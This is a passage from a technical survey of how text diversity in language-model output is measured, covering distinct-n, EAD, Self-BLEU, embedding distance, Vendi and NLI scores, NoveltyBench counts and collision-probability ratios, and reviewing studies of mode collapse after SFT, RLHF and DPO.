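The choice of V matters for large pools, even when V is above 30,000. Liu and colleagues say that it makes little difference above about that size, but this is true only for small pools, where the correction is slight. Changing V from 30,522 to 50,257 would lower AdaLab's score from 9.63 to about 7.1. Systems in the same paper can still be compared if they share one V, but scores from papers with different vocabularies cannot.

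Choosing V is even harder for bigrams. Liu and colleagues derived the correction for single tokens and tested it only on them. The code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, also corrects only single-token scores. For bigrams and trigrams it returns plain distinct-n, with start markers added to each answer. Anyone who wants EAD for longer n-grams, or an average over n = 1 to 5 as in Kirk and colleagues' work, has to decide what V should mean.

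Neither obvious choice of V works well for bigrams. Suppose a pool of 100,000 bigrams contains 60,000 different ones, so distinct-2 is 0.60. If V is the number of tokens, 30,522, the expected number of different bigrams can't exceed 30,522, and EAD is about 2.0. If V is the number of possible bigrams, 30,522² or about 930 million, the expected number is close to 100,000, and EAD is 0.60, the same as distinct-2. Most of those 930 million pairs never occur in English, so a realistic V lies between the two, but the formula gives no way to find it.

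EAD can exceed 1 even when V is correct. If a text has 1,000 tokens, all different, and V = 1,000, its EAD is 1,000/632 = 1.58, because it repeats tokens less than random draws would. Liu and colleagues call values above 1 extremely rare in practice. That is probably true for single words, but such values can easily arise for bigrams when V counts single tokens.

### Comparing equal amounts of text

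A simpler remedy is to score the same amount of text from every model. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) took 10,000 words from each model and cut every answer off after 20 words. Every model's score then has the same denominator. This method requires no assumption about the vocabulary and works as well for bigrams as for words.

The limit on each answer matters as much as the limit on the total. Without it, a model that writes 200-word answers would reach 10,000 words with 50 answers, while a model that writes 50-word answers would need 200 answers. The second sample would cover four times as many prompts, and the additional subjects would introduce new words. The equivalent for per-prompt diversity is to take the same number of answers from each model and the same number of opening words from each answer.

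The drawback of keeping only the first 20 words of each answer is that the score covers only openings. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) found that short stories by two models were especially likely to repeat grammatical patterns at the start, even across different prompts. A score on openings may therefore exaggerate how alike the whole answers are. It can also miss later similarities, such as stories that begin differently but all end in a wedding. Taking a block of equal length from a random place in each answer would avoid favouring openings, but would exclude answers shorter than the block.

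Moving windows are another way to hold the amount of text constant. The moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, slides a fixed-size window along the text one word at a time, computes the ratio for each window and averages the results. Text length then has little effect on the score, but a repeated word lowers it only if both occurrences fall in the same window. With a six-word window, every window of "the cat sat on the mat" contains five different words, so the score is 5/6 = 0.83 whether the sentence appears once or a hundred times in a row. MATTR is therefore suited to finding loops shorter than the window, but is a poor check on whether a model gives the same answer again and again.

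HD-D, a related measure, uses random samples from the whole text instead of windows. It calculates the average number of different words in a sample of fixed size, usually 42 words. Like EAD, it adds up each word's chance of appearing at least once, but it uses the word frequencies in the text itself instead of assuming that all words are equally frequent. If HD-D were applied to a pool of answers, its score would reflect words that many answers share. Like distinct-1, however, it does not take word order into account.

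Switching to a different kind of measure doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends the compression ratio, which compares the size of a text before and after compression, as a fast substitute for type-token scores, but warns that length is an important confound. Some measures have the opposite bias. Deshpande and colleagues note that a score based on the distance in meaning between words tends to favour longer responses, so lengthening a text could lower one diversity score and raise another.

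### Ranking a text among others of its length

Deshpande and colleagues propose the Diversity Decile, which keeps an existing diversity score, such as the type-token ratio, but ranks each text only against others of the same length. They collected 800,000 short stories that Llama-8B and Olmo-7B had written for 40,000 prompts, grouped them by word count, and computed the score thresholds that divide each group into ten equal parts. A new story gets a number from 0 to 9 according to where its score falls in the group with its word count. For example, a 120-word story that scores higher than 73% of the stored 120-word stories has a decile of 7.

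To compare two models, they average the deciles for each and subtract:

ΔDD = average decile of the trained model − average decile of the starting model.

This method estimates how vocabulary grows with length directly from the stored stories, so it needs no theory of that growth. It requires a great many texts of the same kind, however. Thresholds from short stories would mean little for medical advice, and thresholds for a length that few stored stories share would be unreliable. The score also has only ten steps, so a model can improve within a decile without changing its score.

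The main limitation for studying mode collapse is that Deshpande and colleagues' version scores each story separately, so a model that wrote one richly worded story a hundred times would do very well. The method could be extended to sets by storing the distinct-2 of many sets of 16 answers, grouped by total length, and ranking a new set against those in its length group. That would take 16 times as many answers for the same number of stored scores.

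### Longer answers after preference optimisation

Length is a particular problem when comparing a model before and after preference optimisation, because the training often changes how much the model writes. Yang and colleagues found that the base model's answers to requests for help or advice averaged 79 tokens. After training with *RLCD*, they averaged 118 or 108, depending on which model had supplied the preference pairs.

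Suppose a researcher collects one full answer to each of 500 prompts from two models, one whose answers are 79 tokens long and one whose answers are 118. Even if both models chose tokens uniformly at random from the same vocabulary of 30,522, distinct-1 would be about 0.56 for the shorter answers and 0.44 for the longer ones. Real text would give different numbers, but greater length would still lower the score, and a reader who saw only the two scores might mistake the drop for mode collapse.

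Yang and colleagues found no such drop for these prompts when they compared equal amounts of text. Distinct-2 was 76.5% for the base model and 80.9% for both trained versions. The longer answers therefore did not begin more repetitively, though they may have lost variety after the twentieth word.

Preference optimisation doesn't always make answers longer. On a story-outlining task, the base model averaged 159 tokens and the two *RLCD* versions averaged 116 and 139, partly because badly formatted outlines from the base model often ran on to the length limit. Since shorter texts tend to score higher, plain distinct-n could rise in that case even as the model's range narrowed. Selecting training data for diversity can also shorten answers. When Deshpande and colleagues reproduced DivPO, a method that picks preferred answers partly for their diversity, the preferred stories were on average 50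 words shorter than the rejected ones.

A drop in distinct-n is harder to attribute to length if it persists on equal amounts of text. On prompts that tested for harmful answers, one of Yang and colleagues' trained models had a distinct-2 of 42.5%, compared with 74.0% for the base model, although their full answers were almost equally long, at 66.5 and 67.5 tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to repetitive wording in the trained model's refusals, many of which were correct.

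## What kinds of sameness does distinct-n miss?

Even on equal amounts of text, distinct-n detects only repeated wording, so it can be wrong about repeated meaning in both directions. Compare two sets of answers:

- Paraphrases: "the cat sat on the mat", "a feline rested upon some rug", "one kitty perched atop that carpet"
- Colours: "my favourite colour is red", "my favourite colour is blue", "my favourite colour is green"

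The three paraphrases about a cat make the same statement but share no words, so all 15 bigrams are different and distinct-2 is 1.0. The three colour sentences give different answers to a question, but each contains "my favourite", "favourite colour" and "colour is". The set has only six different bigrams out of 12, so distinct-2 is 0.5. Three copies of one colour sentence would score 0.33, so the score for three different answers is closer to the score for exact repetition than to the score for the paraphrases.

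Nonsense gets the highest distinct-n scores of all, because words drawn at random from a large vocabulary hardly ever repeat a bigram. Partly nonsensical text benefits too. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives, for each of several temperatures, five endings that a model wrote for a story about a fire next door. At temperature 0.25, four of the five are "It was a fire", and distinct-2 for the set is 10/21 = 0.48. At 1.1, it is 27/33 = 0.82, helped by endings such as "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

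### Changing the form and the content separately

Tevet and Berant tested what diversity scores respond to. They produced sets of texts while controlling one aspect of diversity, then checked whether a score changed with that aspect. Their three tasks were ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a three-word prompt.

In the temperature test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. In the content test, crowd workers wrote five responses for each prompt, making them as different as possible in content and structure. They then chose one response and rephrased it five times, keeping the content and changing the words. Both of the workers' sets therefore vary in wording, but only the first varies in content.

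Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. A pilot had shown that people give badly written sets low diversity ratings, whereas distinct-n gives them high scores. The raters therefore judged the quality of one response first, and were then told to ignore quality when they judged diversity.

The table gives the rank correlation of three scores with temperature or type of set. The distinct-n score is an average over n = 1 to 5. The embedding score uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to sentences so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

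| Test | Score | Story endings | Replies | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Temperature | sentence embeddings | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Temperature | human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Content | distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Content | sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Content | human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n correlates with temperature more strongly than human ratings do, but it correlates with content diversity much more weakly than they do. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and has less effect on its content. Because the content test has only two kinds of set, a finely graded score that separated them perfectly would reach a correlation of about 0.87 rather than 1, so the human ratings of story endings are almost as good as possible.

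Classification accuracy is easier to interpret. With the best possible cut-off, distinct-n sorted 77% of the story sets, 67% of the reply sets and 68% of the continuation sets into the right group. Guessing would get 50% right. Human ratings sorted 95%, 81% and 89% correctly.

Two sets of replies from the content test show why distinct-n does so badly. The question was what somebody missed in the first 20 minutes. In one set, the replies range from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?", and distinct-2 is 1.0. In the other, all five replies mean "not much", but distinct-2 is 0.93 (14/15).

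Distinct-n did better than chance because new content usually brings new words. Tevet and Berant also released a subset of their data, choosing the sets so that distinct-n has no correlation with content. This subset shows how much the other scores depend on wording. On story endings, the correlation for sentence embeddings fell from 0.75 in the full dataset to 0.63 in the subset. For BERTScore, which compares texts through the embeddings of their individual words, it fell from 0.60 to 0.35.

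The content test examines only the error in the paraphrase example. Workers were encouraged to vary their wording in every set, so no set deliberately combined different answers with a fixed frame, as the colour sentences do. The test therefore doesn't measure how often distinct-n misjudges such sets in real output. That probably depends on the task, since models that answer in a standard format will produce many such frames.

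### What the other measures compute

The other common measures disagree about the two example sets:

| Measure | Paraphrases | Colours | Sign of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | high |
| Self-BLEU | 0 | 0.67 | low |
| Embedding distance, assumed similarities | 0.10 | 0.80 | high |
| Vendi score, similarity from shared bigrams | 3.00 | 1.76 | high |
| Vendi score, assumed similarities of meaning | 1.34 | 2.89 | high |
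| NLI diversity, perfect classifier | −6 | 6 | high |
| distinct_k from NoveltyBench, perfect classifier | 1 | 3 | high |

The assumed similarities are 0.9 for each pair of paraphrases and 0.2 for each pair of colour sentences. A real model would give different values.

**Self-BLEU** is the average BLEU score over all pairs in a set of texts, with one text in each pair used as the reference for the other. BLEU finds the share of a text's single words, bigrams, three-word runs and four-word runs that also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. For two colour sentences, the shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which gives a score of 0.67.

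Because Self-BLEU compares wording, it makes the same two mistakes as distinct-n. It also misses a loop inside one answer if no other answer contains the repeated phrase. Self-BLEU is also slow on large datasets, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimates that Self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours on about 50,000 instructions.

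**The compression ratio** is much faster to compute. It is the total size of the texts divided by their size after they are joined and compressed with gzip. (The text of *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* describes the inverse ratio, but its formula and results use this one.) gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. The example sets are too short for the ratio to mean much, because gzip adds a fixed number of bytes to every file.

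In the paper, the ratio for news summaries cut to equal length was 2.19 for those by journalists and between 2.29 and 2.96 for those by six language models. Like the other word-based scores, the ratio does not detect paraphrases. It can also miss exact repeats that are far apart, because gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 English words, so the order of the texts in a large collection can affect the score.

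A variant replaces each word with its part of speech before compression to detect repeated grammar. This version showed the most differences between people and models among the full-length summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. It would also detect that the three paraphrases have almost the same structure: a determiner, a noun, a verb, a preposition, a determiner and a noun. But "a dog ran in the park" has that structure too, so sentences with the same grammar don't necessarily have the same meaning.

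**Embedding distance** is the usual measure of semantic diversity. It compares texts by their sentence embeddings, so it can reflect that "feline" and "cat" are related. The similarity of two embeddings is usually the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The distance is 1 minus the similarity, averaged over all pairs of answers.

The weakness of embedding distance is that it depends on what the embedding model treats as similar. A model might well place the colour sentences close together because they have the same subject and nearly the same words, and embedding distance would then be wrong in the same way as distinct-2. Some similarity scores hardly vary. For the shortened news summaries, the average BERTScore was between 0.66 and 0.68 for every source, human or model.

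Averaging also hides differences between sets that are already diverse. If a model gives m equally common, completely dissimilar answers, the average distance in a large sample is 1 − 1/m. Doubling m from 2 to 4 raises the average from 0.50 to 0.75, but doubling it from 16 to 32 raises the average only from 0.94 to 0.97.

**The Vendi score** avoids this flattening. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a population as an effective number of species. The score takes in n answers and a similarity function chosen by the user, which must give 1 for an answer compared with itself. It arranges the similarities in an n × n table K, finds the eigenvalues λ of K/n, and computes

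Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The eigenvalues add up to 1 and act like the shares of separate species. If the answers fall into groups, with identical answers inside each group and no similarity between groups, each non-zero eigenvalue is one group's share of the answers. A set of 16 completely dissimilar answers then scores 16, and a set of 32 scores 32.

For three answers whose pairwise similarities all equal s, the eigenvalues are (1 + 2s)/3, (1 − s)/3 and (1 − s)/3. Any two of the colour sentences share three of their four bigrams, so a similarity based on bigrams gives s = 0.75 and a Vendi score of 1.76. The paraphrases share no bigrams, so s = 0 and they get the maximum score of 3. With the assumed similarities of meaning, the colour sentences score higher than the paraphrases. A Vendi score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the similarity function.

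*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to a family of scores that differ in their sensitivity to common and rare items. The infinite-order version responds most strongly to duplicates, while low-order versions respond more to rare items.

**NLI diversity** is higher when replies contradict each other. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, run an NLI classifier on every pair of replies in both directions. A contradiction adds 1 to the score, an entailment subtracts 1, and a neutral pair adds nothing. Three answers make six ordered pairs, so a perfect classifier would find six entailments among the paraphrases. It would find six contradictions among the colour sentences if it treated those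 sentences as coming from one speaker.

On the replies in Tevet and Berant's content test, an NLI diversity score weighted by the classifier's confidence had a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.59 for sentence embeddings and 0.34 for distinct-n. The confidence intervals for the NLI and embedding scores overlap, so neither is clearly better. On the temperature test, the NLI score had a correlation of 0.44, half that of distinct-n.

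The main weakness of NLI diversity is that it gives no credit for unrelated content. "The cat sat on the mat", "a dog ran in the park" and "the bird flew over a house" neither entail nor contradict one another, so they score 0, far below the colours. Counting neutral pairs as diverse would fix this example, but when Stasaski and Hearst tried it, the correlation on the content test dropped to 0.24. The measure works better for short replies that take a position than for stories.

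**The NoveltyBench count** is the easiest to interpret. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names does not count as different. They call the number of different answers among k samples distinct_k.

NoveltyBench's distinct_k is easily confused with distinct-n, and *String Seed of Thought* (2025) shortens the name further, to "Distinct". The k in distinct_k is the number of answers, and the result is a count between 1 and k rather than a share. A "distinct-10" of 2.9 can only be the NoveltyBench measure, because a share can't exceed 1, but a "distinct-2" of 1.0 could mean either that no bigrams repeat or that two answers amount to the same thing.

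To compute the count, a classifier compares each new answer with one random member of every group found so far. The answer joins the first group that matches, or else starts a new one. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 pairs that they had labelled themselves, and report 79% accuracy on 100 further pairs. (An appendix gives 71%.)

Errors at that rate can change the count considerably, because a false match with any existing group prevents a new answer from being counted as different. If a fifth of the comparisons between different answers were wrong, independently of one another, ten different answers would form only five or six groups on average. Errors in the other direction would split equivalent answers and raise the count. Differences between models are therefore more reliable than the counts themselves.

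In tests of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, with ten samples per prompt at temperature 1, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers and Claude 3 Opus 2.04. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74, though it ranks below GPT-4o on a companion score that also weighs quality. The paper also gives a real example of the paraphrase problem. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five printed answers, each worded differently. The paper's eight authors each named a different car when asked the same question.

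### Compared with what?

Even a perfect count of different answers would not establish mode collapse, because some prompts call for more variety than others. Ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" should all be the same, while ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die should give about eight different numbers.

The die example also shows that output can get a normal distinct-n score and still lack variety. Zhang and colleagues list five of GPT-4o's imaginary rolls: 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Four different numbers out of five is roughly what a fair die would give. But these rolls all fall within a span of five numbers, which would happen with a fair die only about 1% of the time, and a reader has to know about the die to notice the problem.

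Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, build the reference level into the measure. They start from the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples for the same prompt coincide. If a source gives answer a with probability p(a), then

C(p) = Σ p(a)².

The inverse, 1/C(p), is the effective number of answers: the number of equally likely answers that would coincide just as often. To compare a model q with a target p, such as the people it is supposed to represent, they divide one collision probability by the other:

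R = C(q)/C(p) = (effective number for the target)/(effective number for the model).

If R is above 1, the model repeats itself more than the target does, which they define as mode collapse. If R is below 1, the model is more varied than the target.

Suppose people choose among four options in the proportions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Their collision probability is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and their effective number of answers is 3.3. A model that chooses them with probabilities of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% has a collision probability of 0.655 and an effective number of 1.5. The ratio of the two collision probabilities, R, is 2.2, so the model's effective number of answers is less than half that of people.

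This effective number gives more weight to common answers than the Vendi score does. For 90 copies of one answer and 10 of a completely different one, the effective number is 1.22 and the Vendi score is 1.38.

The collision probability can be estimated from a finite sample as the share of answer pairs that match, excluding pairs of an answer with itself. Unlike distinct-n, this estimate has the same expected value for ten answers as for 1,000.

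Matching is straightforward for surveys because respondents choose from a list. Skobelev and colleagues used two US surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, along with data from 22 countries in the World Values Survey. They grouped respondents by demographic characteristics such as age, sex and education. Each prompt described a member of one group and asked the model to pick a lettered option. The researchers read the probability of each letter directly from the model, so they didn't need to sample answers. They then compared R across thousands of question-group combinations, each with at least 60 respondents.

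They tested four small models before and after further training on human answers. The versions they call "base" were already instruction-tuned. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the survey, so their effective number of answers was about one-third to two-thirds of the human number. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started between 0.99 and 1.10.

A model can have a ratio near 1 and still favor the wrong answers. If the model in the four-option example chose the options with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, R would be exactly 1, although the order of popularity would be reversed. Something similar happened with Qwen3.5-2B. For every model and survey, including this one, the median distance from the human distribution was at least 0.318 at the start, so in a typical case about a third of the probability or more would have to move to other options to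 match the human distribution.

Conversely, a model that closely imitates the target must have about the right diversity. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities C(p) and C(q) differ by at most the square root of KL(p‖q), the divergence of the model from the target. If that divergence is 0.01, they differ by at most 0.1. In the experiments, training on more than about 3,000 survey answers brought the median ratio within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. Training on fewer could move the ratio further from 1, as with Qwen3.5-2B, which rose to 2.22 on the General Social Survey before it came back down.

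Long answers almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues replaced the chance of a match with the average similarity of two samples. (With cosine similarity between embeddings, this average equals 1 minus the embedding distance.) They applied it to CodeNet, a collection of programs that people submitted to programming contests. For each problem, they compared the structure of 32 programs from a model with that of accepted human solutions in Python, ignoring comments, layout and variable names.

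Before further training, the two Qwen models had median ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, meaning they were more varied than people. The two Gemma models were less varied than people, though one was only slightly so, with a ratio of 1.04. The other, gemma-3-4b-it, had the highest ratio, 1.64, and had also had the highest ratios in the surveys. Qwen3.5-4B had clearly too little variety in the surveys but too much in the programs.

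The evidence that models can be more varied than people is weaker than the survey evidence for collapse. The comparison includes only programs that Python can parse. Before training, 43% of Qwen3.5-2B's output and 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's could be parsed, compared with 95% and 99% for the Gemma models. Decoding settings also differed, with Qwen3.5-4B writing out its reasoning by default. Every human solution had passed the contest's tests, but a model's program could parse and still be wrong, so some of the models' extra variety may come from different mistakes.

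A ratio of 1.64 for programs is also not comparable with 1.64 for survey answers. R can't exceed 1/C(p), because similarity can't exceed 1. If human programs for a problem have an average similarity of 0.5, even a model that writes the same program every time has an R of only 2.

How varied a model's answers should be depends partly on what the model is for. One person asked repeatedly about the best car will probably name the same one each time, while a crowd will name many, and Zhang and colleagues don't settle which a model should resemble. Their eight authors all came from one institution, so they regard their own answers as a low estimate of human variety. The natural way to find out what a stage of training did is to compare the model with its version before that stage, using the same prompts, decoding settings and number of answers. That comparison can show that the model's answers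 became less varied, even if they remain more varied than people's.

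## Does distinct-n fall after preference optimisation?

Preference optimisation can raise or lower distinct-n. Kirk and colleagues found that it cut the score for short summaries almost to its minimum. In the figures for newer models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), it raised the score on most tasks. In both experiments the answers to a prompt became more alike in meaning, so this word-based score can rise even when diversity in meaning falls.

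### Reddit summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk et al. (2024) used models that are now several generations old, but their design isolates the effect of RLHF well. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then applied RLHF to this SFT model, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Both the SFT and RLHF models wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

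RLHF greatly lowered per-prompt EAD and embedding distance but left NLI diversity about the same. Across prompts, the scores fell only slightly. These results appear only as charts, but the paper gives exact figures for OPT, an older family of base models that Kirk and colleagues trained on the same task in five sizes. The table shows the smallest and the largest, averaged over three versions of the training data:

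| Score | 125M, SFT | 125M, RLHF | 6.7B, SFT | 6.7B, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt EAD | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Per-prompt embedding distance | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Per-prompt NLI diversity | 0.26 | −1.08 | 0.06 | −1.54 |
| Across-prompt EAD | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Across-prompt embedding distance | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Across-prompt NLI diversity | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

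A per-prompt EAD of 0.07 is about as low as the score can go. If a model gives the same answer 16 times and the answer repeats none of its own n-grams, distinct-n is 1/16, or 0.0625, and EAD is almost the same for text this short. For most posts, the largest RLHF model must have written nearly the same summary every time. The smallest one scored 0.15, as it would if its 16 outputs were copies of two or three summaries with no wording in common.

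The choice of pool also affects the result. The largest model's across-prompt EAD was 0.87 both before and after RLHF, so a researcher who collected one summary per post would have found no change, because differences between the posts kept the summaries varied.

The evidence for per-prompt collapse is far stronger than that for across-prompt collapse. Kirk and colleagues describe the small across-prompt drop in LLaMA as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's outputs alike even for different inputs. The OPT results weaken that claim. The drop is clear at 125 million parameters, but at 6.7 billion all three across-prompt scores are identical for SFT and RLHF.

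The results on summaries provide little evidence about chatbots, however. Kirk and colleagues also ran initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions and found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that the diversity measures were the reason, since these suit outputs of about a sentence. Instruction-following answers are much longer, and RLHF models tend to write the longest ones.

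Another possibility is that the SFT model had little diversity left to lose. Its training answers came from text-davinci-003, which was an RLHF model. If those answers were already narrow, fine-tuning on them would have made the SFT model narrow too, and the comparison would have missed most of the loss. No experiment in the paper separates these explanations.

### The same phrases at matched n-gram diversity

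A second experiment showed that a model's outputs can be very repetitive even when their n-gram diversity score is normal. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sampled 100 continuations of each of 80 short prompts from base models and their RLHF versions, including Llama 2 70B. To give both kinds of model similar n-gram diversity, it set top-p to 0.7 for the base models and 0.9 for the RLHF models, which suggests that the RLHF models would have scored lower at the same setting.

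Even after this adjustment, the RLHF model reused long phrases much more than the base model did. On average, its most common run of ten tokens appeared in about 60% of the continuations of a prompt, and about a quarter of the continuations contained the same run of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. Almost twice as many continuations shared a run of ten tokens for the RLHF model as for the base model.

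These phrases hardly affect distinct-2. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 300 tokens each, and 60 of them contain the same ten-token phrase. The answers contain 29,900 bigrams in total. The phrase accounts for 540 of these, but only nine are distinct, so it lowers distinct-2 by 531/29,900, or less than 0.02. Six such phrases would lower it by about 0.11. A reader would notice the repetition at once, but slightly more varied wording elsewhere in the answers could cancel its effect on the score.

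To find where the shared phrases occurred, Li, Shi and colleagues lined up the 100 continuations with MAFFT, a program biologists use to align genetic sequences. They looked for "anchor spans", stretches of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the continuations. When the prompt asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all the RLHF answers contained several identical spans in the same order, while the base model's continuations had no such shared sequence. The overlap among the RLHF answers was greatest near the beginning and the end.

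The experiment also shows why diversity at each token differs from diversity among whole answers. When the RLHF model continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base model. But on human-written text, the RLHF model spread its probability over slightly more tokens than the base model did. The RLHF model could therefore appear less or more diverse than the base model in a test of next-token probabilities, depending on whether the test used model-written or human-written text.

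Li, Shi and colleagues compared only the base model with the finished one, so the difference includes the effect of SFT. A base model is also not trained specifically to treat a prompt as a question. It may continue the prompt as a forum thread, an exam paper or an advertisement, so some of its variety may come from writing different kinds of text.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Researchers need a copy of a model from each training stage to find out which stage reduces its diversity. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, earlier studies reached different conclusions about which stage was responsible. *Attributing mode collapse in the fine-tuning of large language models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) traced the loss of diversity on creative tasks to the reward step. *Mind the gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found the steepest drop at DPO in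 story writing, while *Assessing diversity collapse in reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) pointed to SFT.

Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They tested the base model and 12 models that descend from it:

- Three Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. SFT used about 2.3 million examples from only two teacher models. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
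- Three Instruct models, which answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. DPO and reinforcement learning again followed.
- Six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning here mainly rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems, so only the DPO stage is preference optimisation in the usual sense.

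Each model generated 16 answers to each prompt, usually with 500 prompts per task, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The 15 tasks ranged from maths and programming to news summaries, stories and contested moral questions. For the Think models, Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before scoring the final answers.

Averaged over the tasks, embedding distance changed at each stage by the following percentages of the base model's value:

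| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO reduced diversity much more in the Instruct models than in the Think models, probably because SFT had already left the Think models with little diversity. A researcher who tested only the Think models would conclude that preference optimisation barely reduces diversity, although both sets of models ended up with similarly low diversity.

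Instruct's SFT started from a Think model that had already lost 62%, not from the base model, so the −38 for Instruct reflects a partial recovery of diversity at this stage. Karouzos and colleagues credit the broader training data, but acknowledge that the recovery may partly be a general effect of retraining a collapsed model. On IFEval, which tests instruction following with checkable formats, and WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, Instruct was still less diverse after SFT than Think.

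EAD moved in nearly the opposite direction. These averages come from the results for the 15 tasks:

| Stage | Think, EAD | Think, embedding distance | Instruct, EAD | Instruct, embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| After SFT | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| After DPO | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

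DPO alone raised EAD on 13 of the 15 tasks for Think and 12 for Instruct, but it lowered embedding distance on 12 tasks for Think and 14 for Instruct. A developer who tracked only EAD during these runs would have concluded that both models were becoming more varied.

The contrast is greatest for stories written from the WritingPrompts dataset. Between the base model and the finished Think model, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score, an effective number of different answers, fell from 6.9 to 2.6 out of 16. The AI judge GPT-4.1 mini preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

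Both finished models had lower EAD than the base model on five tasks: short news summaries (XSum), two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH-Algebra) and two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP). On GSM8K, for example, EAD fell from 0.45 to 0.32 for Think and to 0.36 for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues therefore generalise too far when they say that EAD stays level or rises and conclude that the collapse is "semantic, not lexical".

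The evidence that meaning narrowed also depends heavily on one embedding model. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings, so its agreement is not independent confirmation, as the paper acknowledges. NLI diversity changed much less. On stories, it fell from 1.16 to 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, where 1 means that sentences neither support nor contradict each other. But two stories with the same plot can easily consist of such sentences, so NLI is a weak test of story diversity. Still, the drops in embedding distance are probably too large and widespread for a fault in the embeddings to explain them all.

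Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written-out reasoning makes the answers alike by having the Think models skip it. They report that diversity did not recover on any task. This holds for maths, where embedding distance on GSM8K was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without. But their figures show that diversity recovered considerably for summaries, from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts and from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

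The summaries also got worse. Without reasoning, the share that the AI judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 38.2% to 12.5% for Reddit posts and from 97.8% to 49.6% for the articles. Much of the recovered variety may therefore come from bad summaries. EAD again changed in the opposite direction, falling from 0.78 to 0.56 for the posts and from 0.59 to 0.46 for the articles.

### Why the base model scores so low

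The base model's EAD for stories is surprisingly low, at 0.23. Its 16 stories differ from each other more than any finished model's do, yet they contain few different n-grams. The base model probably gets stuck repeating the same text within a story, which lowers pooled distinct-n just as repetition between stories does.

Loops within individual stories could produce a score this low even if the stories had nothing in common. Suppose each of 16 stories starts with 200 tokens of new text and then repeats one 20-token sentence until it reaches 1,000 tokens. If nothing else repeats within or across stories, each story has 220 different bigrams out of 999, and distinct-2 for the whole pool is 0.22.

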